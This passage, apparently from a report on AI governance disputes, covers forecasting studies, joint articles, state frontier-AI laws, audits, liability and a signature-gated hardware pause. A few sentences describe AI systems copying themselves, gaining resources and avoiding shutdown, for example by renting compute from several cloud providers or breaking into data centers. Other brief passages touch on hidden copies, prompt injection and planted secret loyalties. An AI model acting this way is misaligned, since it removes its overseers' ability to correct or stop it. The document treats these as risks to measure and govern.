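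Even a factual disagreement may be impossible to settle soon. Truong and colleagues think that experiments or simulations could help answer some questions, such as what effects regulation would have. They expect evidence to be much less useful for deciding whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes from the people using it.

### How much each kind of disagreement explains

In the same-probabilities test, the threshold for w is the fall in extinction risk divided by the rise in dictatorship risk, so it doesn't depend on the starting risks. For each of four forecasts, the table shows what happens when two people with very different values both accept it.

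| Effect of centralizing, in percentage points | Threshold for w | Someone with a w of 0.3 | Someone with a w of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction down 4, dictatorship up 6 | 0.67 | Centralizes | Decentralizes |
| Extinction down 20, dictatorship up 6 | 3.3 | Centralizes | Centralizes |
| Extinction down 4, dictatorship up 0.5 | 8 | Centralizes | Centralizes |
| Extinction down 0.5, dictatorship up 6 | 0.08 | Decentralizes | Decentralizes |

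Their values divide them only when the two changes are similar in size. Experts' forecasts differ by far more than that. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists guesses from 0% by LeCun to almost 100% by Yampolskiy. Many people on opposite sides would therefore probably agree on a policy if they agreed on the facts.

Factual disagreements therefore probably explain most of the dispute. They explain nearly all of MIRI's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who support open models partly because of their doubts about uncontrollable superintelligence. Even the pluralists, who object on openly moral grounds, accept that a single project might be the least bad option.

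Values probably matter more among people who already see both extinction and dictatorship as serious dangers, such as Buterin and some supporters of a national project. If they came to agree that centralizing would lower the risk of extinction by a few percentage points but raise the risk of dictatorship by a few points, more evidence about AI might not bring them closer to agreement on what to do. They would have to bargain over how much of each risk to accept, or find a plan that reduced both.

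Researchers could test this by giving people on both sides several sets of fixed probabilities, describing the dictatorship in the same detail to everyone, and asking which policy they would choose. They could then ask for each person's own probabilities. If centralizers and decentralizers mostly chose the same policies when given the same probabilities, their dispute would be mainly factual. Forecasting studies that bring together AI skeptics and worried experts would be a good place to run this test.

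## What happened when opponents mapped their disagreements

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It asked them to work out why they disagreed. Other opponents have since tried writing a research agenda, publishing a joint article and debating in public.

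### Skeptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, is the fullest record of such an attempt. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two of them experts in relevant fields. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

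| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

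The gap between the two groups' forecasts hardly narrowed. The worried experts' median fell by 5 percentage points, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

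The skeptics and the worried experts both expected very capable AI this century, and their forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents.

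Some skeptics gave low forecasts but were still concerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability of a disaster and still agree that governments should act.

The study is less useful for deciding who should control AI. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its annual GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count, so someone who feared that most could still forecast a risk near zero. The study also focused on AI catastrophe as a whole rather than on particular risks. FRI's chief executive has since said that superforecasters and experts tend to be fairly close on AI's risks in biology and cybersecurity,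 the two fields that matter most to the dispute over open release.

Some of the gap may come from how people express ignorance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face you can see and possibly on three others. You know of one star, so you might say the chance of rolling a star is 1/6. But four faces could have one, so 4/6 is a reasonable answer if someone asks whether a star *could* come up. A skeptic who counts only dangers supported by evidence and an expert who counts every danger she can't rule out might know the same things but give very different numbers. Asking each person for both a low and a high figure would reveal this.

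### The search for a shared crux

FRI also asked participants to find questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of the answers were due by 2030. Participants made conditional forecasts, stating in advance what they would believe after each possible answer.

For example, a worried expert might put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and give some event a 20% chance. If the event happened, she would lower her risk estimate to 6.2%, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent because their weighted average is 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). Writing down these estimates beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

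One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried expert by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

This example shows why it is hard to do better. Suppose a worried expert is at 25% and a skeptic is at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The expert thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find the capability, and would move to 35% if it did and 10% if it didn't. The skeptic thinks the chance is 10%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap would grow to 29.5 points if METR found the capability and shrink to 9.5 if it didn't. If the true chance is 35%, halfway between their guesses, the gap will average 16.5 points.

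If they had both given the finding the same probability, and that probability was right, the gap could not have shrunk on average, because each person's current forecast already accounts for both possible answers. Opponents can expect an event to move their forecasts closer together only if they disagree about how likely it is. But in FRI's previous tournament, in 2022, superforecasters and experts often agreed about the next few years of AI and disagreed mainly about what would follow.

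The worried experts' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the skeptics, but they said demonstrations would. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy, or from progress in many of its abilities. Both expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which could mean that they trust their peers' judgment or dislike disagreeing with them.

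Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to say which group forecast better. The METR question could resolve by early 2027 if Cotra is right about how soon AI agents will be able to run hidden copies of themselves, but people could still disagree about what counts as avoiding shutdown. One reader of the study pointed out that an AI might rent computers from several cloud companies, so that some copies survive if one company cuts it off, or it might do something much harder and break into secure private data centers.

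The closest thing to a later check is a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament. It found that the two groups, though they agreed about the near future, had both badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to results on AI tests that had since occurred.

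### The Columbia Convening

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, held in San Francisco in November 2024, addressed the more practical question of how to make open models safer. More than 45 people from universities, companies, civil society and government took part in the meeting and six weeks of preparation. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Tang and Weedon, 2025) presents the proceedings.

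The working groups agreed on a research agenda. They found too few tests for models that work with images or in many languages, and weak defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They also thought that the communities most affected by AI had too little say. Their five priorities were to:

- give affected people a role in safety work
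- build content filters that will keep working as models change
- develop safety tools that the whole industry can share
- test safeguards for AI agents rigorously
- broaden the list of harms that researchers look for

Shared tools are especially useful for open models, since a hospital running its own copy needs a filter it can install itself. But someone who downloads a model to do harm can leave the filter out, so people can agree on all five priorities and still disagree about whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

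The two sides were also unevenly represented among the participants. According to Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, the series began with a 2023 open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" and attracted more than 1,800 signatures. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* describes a community that favors decentralized, pluralistic approaches. The Convening was therefore a poor test of whether centralizers would change their minds about open release, though it was a good way to plan research.

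Unlike most such exercises, the meeting had a way to reach people in government. France co-sponsored it, the French AI minister gave the closing remarks, and the recommendations informed the international AI summit that France hosted in February 2025.

### A joint article by two opposing teams

At a two-day workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised that they couldn't find any. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November, grew out of this discussion.

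Carlini then drafted a statement based on his conversations with both teams. Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan rewrote it until they were all satisfied that it represented their views. It lists 11 points of agreement and records where their agreement ends.

| Subject | What both teams accept | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | AI may outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores reveal about AI's ability to do real jobs |
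| Everyday tasks | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unreliable at tasks like booking a flight on an ordinary website | Whether developers will probably fix this within 10 years or need much longer |
| AI that can do virtually everything people do | It probably won't arrive before 2029 | Whether it will probably arrive within a decade, and whether a laboratory could build it without long experience in the real world |
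| Alignment | It is unsolved, and no AI should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on AI far more capable than people |
| AI that improves itself | A rapid jump in ability that a company kept secret would be dangerous | Whether obstacles outside the laboratory would prevent such a jump |

Both teams would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as data centers and nuclear weapons. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and they want governments to protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can learn to use it.

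Nobody reported switching sides. The three *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates for AGI from 2028 to 2030, 2031 to 2035, and 2031 to 2033, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model. As in FRI's study, people attributed much of their change in view to something other than their opponents' arguments.

The article also leaves out most of the dispute over centralizing. None of its 11 points deals with who may publish a model's weights, how many companies should build frontier AI, or who should be able to stop them. A supporter of MIRI's treaty and a supporter of open models could both accept nearly all of the article.

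Both teams expect high test scores and unreliable assistants over the next few years, so seeing those things won't show which team is right about the 2030s. The teams have been working on measurements that would distinguish between their two predicted futures earlier, which is probably more useful than a longer list of agreements.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against seeking a middle ground between the two positions. They see each position as a worldview with its own assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence, so a mixture could easily contradict itself. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. Their opponents at the AI Futures Project likewise call the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic".

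Differences like these make it easy for people to talk past each other. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045 and considered the lack of a detailed scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are not very useful, because the outcome depends on choices that people and institutions have yet to make.

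Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar problem with Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, over whether AI could become much better than people at predicting elections. Alexander argued that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible forecaster. But Narayanan and Kapoor had been comparing AI with trained teams that use computers, so his argument about the human brain didn't address their claim.

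Their warning against blending beliefs doesn't apply to someone who is simply unsure which worldview is right. FRI's two final medians average about 10%, a forecast that neither group's reasoning supports. But someone who gives each group a 50% chance of being right can consistently reach the same number. She should then look for policies that work tolerably well whichever group is right, and for evidence of which one is.

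Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs, and they expect even the easy policies to be hard to carry out. After taking part in eight to ten moderated conversations in about a year, they prefer them to exchanges of essays. Speakers can clear up a misunderstanding immediately, and because the recording is edited before release, they can ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask in public.

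### Debates in 2026

The best-known public debate of 2026 was between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, who both distrust central control. Verdon founded the computing company Extropic and, under the name Beff Jezos, promotes e/acc, the full-speed movement that Buterin rejects. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* lists two moderators, Eddy Lazzarin of the investment firm a16z crypto and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs. Lazzarin was not a neutral choice, since *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a16z's April repost of the debate, links to an episode in which he argues against an AI pause.

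The two men spent about 18 minutes on open software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices, and about 8 on whether to slow AI down. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he doesn't oppose AGI but would consider it safer if it arrived in eight years instead of four. He argued that computing power can't speed up the work of involving people and respecting their circumstances.

That claim could have become a useful crux. Each man could have estimated the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived in four years and in eight, and the benefits lost by waiting. If Verdon thought the extra years would barely reduce the risk, the two could have discussed how people would use the time. If he thought they would reduce it a lot, but not enough to justify the lost benefits, the dispute would be mostly about values.

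In November, Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centers. He had already supported temporary cuts in computing power in 2025, so his position should not be credited to the debate. His exchange with Kokotajlo that year produced clearer concessions than the debate did, perhaps because they answered each other in writing.

Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, tried a more structured format at a conference in Berkeley in June 2026. He divided his case for expecting human extinction from AI into three claims: superintelligence is coming soon, nobody will align the first systems, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. Audience members challenged him on one claim at a time and voted on when to replace the challenger. This made it easier to see which claim a person rejected. But Shapira was both the host and an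 advocate, and winning over a crowd is different from finding out what would change an opponent's mind.

Organizers can at least measure whether a discussion changes the audience's views. Kestin and Soares (2026) gave people identical surveys before and after a Harvard event on extinction risk in March and matched the answers of 89 of them (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Soares was also the speaker, so it would be better for independent researchers to run the next survey. Repeating it some months later would show whether any change lasts.

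### What worked and who was missing

Few of these exercises changed anyone's conclusion, but that is a lot to expect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run studies with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. One wrote that the work had shown the conditions under which each side's intuition held. Similar findings would be valuable in the AI dispute, where defenders may be able to keep up with attackers in software but not in biology.

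Precise questions and conditional forecasts worked best for finding out what evidence each side needed. Without them, FRI might have spent years studying the economic effects of AI, which neither group considered decisive. These methods work less well when people disagree about rights, since no forecast can settle whether anyone is entitled to a monopoly. Joint authorship was better at preventing misunderstandings, because each team could reject any sentence that misrepresented it. But joint authors can reach agreement by leaving out whatever they disagree about.

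None of these exercises paired supporters of central control with opponents and asked them to settle that question. FRI's participants disagreed about the size of the danger, the *Asterisk* writers mainly about speed, and Buterin and Verdon about how fast to go without central control. *Why They Disagree*, the podcast study, also compared optimists with pessimists. A more useful exercise would pair people who drafted MIRI's treaty with people who publish open models. Each person could estimate the chances of extinction and of lasting dictatorship under a halt, a single project, licensed competition and unrestricted release. They could then take the same-probabilities test to see how much of their dispute is about values.

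Governments should take part too, since they would have to enforce a halt or decide whether to share power in a joint project. Of these exercises, only the Columbia Convening gave them a clear role. Officials may not be able to speak frankly in public, but private, edited conversations like the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could help. Including American and Chinese officials would be particularly useful, because each side's plans depend on guesses about what the other country would accept.

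Countries without frontier developers have different interests from countries with them. A health official in Kenya might want open models because a foreign company can't withdraw them, but also want strict limits on biological capabilities because her hospitals would struggle in a pandemic. An exercise that included her might reveal cruxes that participants from the leading AI countries had missed, such as whether a licensing body would guarantee poorer countries access to the models it approved.

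## Measures that both sides can accept

Centralizers and decentralizers can support the same law even if their forecasts differ. A measure is an acceptable compromise if each side, given its own beliefs, prefers it to the status quo. A plan halfway between their proposals may not meet this standard, because one side may consider it worse than doing nothing.

As in the same-probabilities test, suppose a centralizer considers permanent dictatorship 0.3 times as bad as extinction and a decentralizer considers it 1.5 times as bad. This time, each also has their own forecast, given in percentage points.

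| Measure | On the centralizer's forecast | On the decentralizer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Merge half of the leading AI companies | Extinction down 2, dictatorship up 0.5: a gain of 1.85 | Extinction down 0.2, dictatorship up 1: a loss of 1.3 |
| Make companies disclose dangerous capabilities | Extinction down 0.5, dictatorship unchanged: a gain of 0.5 | Extinction unchanged, dictatorship down 0.4: a gain of 0.6 |

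The partial merger is halfway between the two sides' positions, but the decentralizer would reject it. Both sides would accept disclosure, though they expect it to prevent different disasters.

### A proposal from two opponents

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety and held them liable for taking too little care. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, disagreed about the bill. A few weeks later, in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures that they both supported:

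- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it had achieved the capability, and a government body could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Companies would publish their reasons for believing that their models won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions if necessary. They would not need a regulator's approval.
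- The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

Centralizers would get earlier warning of dangerous models, and decentralizers would get some protection against a secret concentration of power. Kokotajlo and Ball worried that only AI companies and a few top officials might know about a world-changing system. No regulator would gain the power to decide who may build AI.

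Publishing a model's principles would do little to expose a secret loyalty, because a company that planted one would leave it out. An employee who knew about it could still report it. The first measure also depends on how a company interprets its own safety plan. A company and its reviewers can disagree about whether there is anything to announce, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold showed.

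### What became law

Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law protects whistleblowers, lets companies and the public report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

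According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Illinois and California both define such a risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

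The Illinois law leaves out the first measure that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed. A company does not have to publish its risk assessment of a new model until it deploys the model, which may be months after it first sees a dangerous capability. That delay would matter most in a fast takeoff.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. But a company might argue that a hack isn't a critical safety incident if it hurt nobody.

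The penalties are also small. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. The Illinois law will therefore work mainly by embarrassing companies that break it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Decentralizers can welcome this because it spares small companies and ordinary users. Centralizers can object that a small developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model while escaping the heaviest duties.

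| Law or promise | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits due from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual audits |
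| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; SB 813 takes effect January 1, 2027 | Standards for auditors, within a voluntary system of assessments |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill that one of its authors is rewriting | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing that a court can enforce |

### The fight over state laws

Some opponents of these laws belong to neither camp. In February 2026, the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", and the bill later failed in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would have required safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But none of the administration's main attempts to override these laws has been a statute, according to Broadband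 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress could override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, instead proposed a federal "floor" that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She would also require disclosure and audits when AI helps build new AI, which could fill the gap left by the Illinois law. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

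Federal minimum standards that states can exceed are a better compromise than a single national rulebook. Centralizers would get a baseline in every state, and decentralizers would keep 50 legislatures that could go further. Technology companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. Congress may take a while to pass either kind of law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

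### Whether transparency would slow a race

Companies can disclose a danger and continue developing AI anyway. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* gives an example from Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety efforts. He noted that Anthropic had no plan to reach, by 2026, the level of security that AGI would require, although its chief executive was predicting AGI by then. Disclosure could also speed up a race by showing rivals what is possible.

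Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that disclosures can help policymakers decide whether they need stricter rules. This is a good reason to start with transparency, but disclosures help only if policymakers act on what they learn. Kokotajlo has since discussed a more ambitious project, AI 2040, with Lawfare. The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, part of a proposed deal between the United States and China, considers who should have real-time access to data centers. Many people who support whistleblower protection would not support such access.

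### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from relying on companies' own reports to verifying them. The auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the companies must publish redacted versions of their reports.

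With audits, centralizers would learn whether companies follow their own safety rules, and decentralizers would get a check that neither the company nor the government runs. But the auditors will examine whether a company complies with the law and has good internal controls, not whether its models are safe, so a company could pass by following a weak safety plan.

Legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before it became law. In its analysis of a later bill, *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that trade groups call the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", with no common standards for audits or auditors. The two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 address that problem. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system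 in which expert organizations can assess AI models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Illinois will require audits, and California's laws may help produce enough qualified auditors to do them.

Audits may favor large companies because much of the cost is fixed. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. Illinois exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, so the burden would be heaviest for those just above that threshold.

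Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that choose and pay them, and Utah lawmakers are considering this problem. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested funding evaluators through government or a shared pool so that they would not depend financially on any developer. If companies paid into the pool in proportion to their revenue, smaller ones would pay less.

Auditors who can only publish their findings are easier for both sides to accept than auditors who can veto a model's release. Many centralizers would want a veto. Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block models that fail tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and compared this to aviation regulation. Decentralizers would have more reason to object if auditors had that power, because whoever licensed the auditors could influence who may release AI.

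### Promises without a law

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Centralizers could see audits begin at several companies at once, before the Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028. But Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. Decentralizers who fear that a president and a few AI companies could become too close may prefer a law that courts enforce.

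Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company. Anthropic promised on September 12 to accept them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Such evaluators could notice a problem in an unreleased model as the problem arises, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's August report came out in November. This speed makes them especially valuable to people who expect a fast takeoff. The joint article in Asterisk also supported regular independent evaluations during training, so people who expect slower progress can accept the idea too.

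Evaluators who can't publish what they find are much less useful. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how evaluators such as METR must justify in advance everything they want to publish. Anthropic's June proposal would protect confidential information but otherwise leave evaluators largely free to publish, including about a company's conduct during the review. An evaluator should insist on those terms in writing before starting work.

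Voluntary promises can also lapse, as Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards did in February. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to comply with their published safety plans. If a company put its promise to host evaluators in its plan, the state could penalize it for shutting them out. The company could still change the plan, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

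### Who should pay for harm

Buterin prefers legal liability to many other rules because it doesn't depend on guessing which models will be dangerous. In *d/acc*, he criticizes SB 1047 for relying on a training-cost threshold of $100 million, since DeepSeek trained a strong model for $6 million. The thresholds in the newer state laws could become outdated too.

Buterin would first make users liable, since they decide what to do with an AI system. This would encourage them to choose tools that do what they ask, and would give developers less reason to monitor customers or keep models closed. Some users are anonymous or have too little money to pay for a disaster, so he would also consider liability for developers and for deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service. He thinks open models are a manageable exception because the most powerful models will probably be closed. That is less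 reassuring when open models are only months behind closed ones.

His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose better security costs a hospital $1 million and cuts the chance of a hijacking from 2% to 0.5%. If a hijacking would do $100 million of damage to other people, the upgrade prevents an average of $1.5 million in damage. A hospital liable for all the damage should therefore buy the upgrade.

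But if the hospital could pay only $20 million before going bankrupt, the upgrade would reduce its expected bill by $300,000, so it would save money by skipping the upgrade. Mandatory insurance could fix this, because an insurer that had to cover the full damage could charge careless hospitals more. The insurance would also raise costs for poor hospitals that already struggle to secure old software.

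Centralizers can support liability rules because they discourage recklessness, and decentralizers can support them because they let people build and use AI without permission. Liability doesn't help with extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Buterin acknowledges that it also wouldn't solve the risk from militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. In late 2026, advocates were still asking Congress for AI liability rules. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, included such rules in a plan that would also let the government halt catastrophically risky models. Decentralizers may find that power harder to accept.

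### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but she doesn't think governments can keep dangerous capabilities away from them indefinitely. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but matching any earlier model quickly gets cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Soil contains traces of uranium, so police would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

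She would instead use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. Better forecasts would start the buffer earlier, and limited delays in releasing open models would make it end later.

Suppose testers foresee a capability six months before any model has it, and open models gain it six months after the first model does. The buffer is then 12 months, and delaying open release by three months extends it to 15. That should be long enough for many organizations to repair known software flaws, but far too short to equip most buildings to resist a pandemic. If AI progressed ten times faster, the 12-month buffer would shrink to about five weeks.

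Toner acknowledges that her plan could fail if AI progresses very fast. She also limits it to misuse, because people have experience adapting to dangerous tools but not to machines smarter than they are. The plan would therefore offer little to someone who mainly fears misalignment.

Delaying the release of open models could satisfy many people on both sides. Toner says that some supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of only a year or two. Decentralizers would want a fixed end date, and both sides would need foreign developers such as Z.ai to cooperate.

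### Paying for defenses

A buffer is useful only if people use it to prepare. Toner suggests helping power and water companies improve their security, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for new diseases. She calls these examples a sketch because she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim as reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

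Public funding for defense is a good compromise because it is useful whether or not restrictions work. Defenses protect people if someone steals a restricted model, and they may be the only protection people have if restrictions fail. But governments would need to choose projects carefully. Buterin's concern about research that makes viruses more dangerous is a good reason to keep such research out of a defense program, even if its supporters say it will help prepare for pandemics.

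### What each side gains

| Measure | What centralizers gain | What decentralizers gain | Who still objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Earlier warning of dangerous models | Less chance of a secret seizure of power | The Trump administration, when states impose it; people who think only a halt will work |
| Published audits | Evidence of whether companies follow their safety plans | A check that neither companies nor governments run | Companies that face high fixed costs; trade groups that want clear standards first |
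| Embedded evaluators | A view of unreleased models | Outsiders who can expose abuse | People who doubt that evaluators will be free to publish |
| Liability | A cost for recklessness | Freedom to build without permission | Open-model developers, if they must pay for strangers' misuse |
| Public funding for defense | Protection if a model leaks | Less need for surveillance | People who think attackers will always stay ahead |
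| Short delays before open release | Time to prepare | Eventual access for everyone | Small security teams that want the models immediately |

None of these measures would let anyone stop a training run that was going wrong. People who expect AI to spread slowly and defenders to keep up might want nothing more. Those who expect a fast takeoff can support every measure in the table and still want a way to pause the hardware.

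## Designs that combine a strong brake with divided power

Anyone who can pause the world's AI hardware has enormous power, so supporters of a pause have to decide who could start one and who could end it. Several proposals centralize one function, such as training the largest models or pausing AI chips, and leave the rest to many actors.

### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin suggests in *d/acc* that a trusted chip in new industrial AI hardware could make his temporary cut in computing power possible. The chip would let the hardware run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt. Refusing to sign would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99%.

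The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop most chips while keeping one army's or company's chips running. Buterin prefers this to a law ordering data centers to shut down, because governments could exempt their own militaries.

The number of signatures required matters as much as who provides them. If the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body can halt it. If it needs two, any two bodies can keep it running despite the third's objection, or halt it by refusing together. Suppose each body independently has a 70% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency, and a 5% chance of refusing for a bad reason, such as error or blackmail, in an ordinary year.

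| Signatures needed | Who can halt the hardware | Chance of a halt in an emergency | Chance of a needless halt in an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | Any one body | 97% | 14% |
| Two of three | Any two bodies | 78% | 0.7% |
| One of three | Only all three together | 34% | 0.01% |

Someone who thinks a missed emergency could kill everyone should prefer the first rule, even though it would cause a needless halt about every seven years. The second rule makes more sense for people who think such emergencies are very unlikely.

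All three bodies would also have to agree to a restart. Buterin's outline sets no time limit on the pause, so one body could make it permanent by refusing to sign. Designers could reduce this danger by having the hardware accept two signatures instead of three once a pause had lasted a year.

Nobody could use the switch to run AI alone, but a country could still gain an advantage from a halt. Suppose a government secretly keeps chips that don't need signatures, equal to 0.5% of the world's computing power. If a halt cut the world's running computing power by 99%, that government would have half of what remained.

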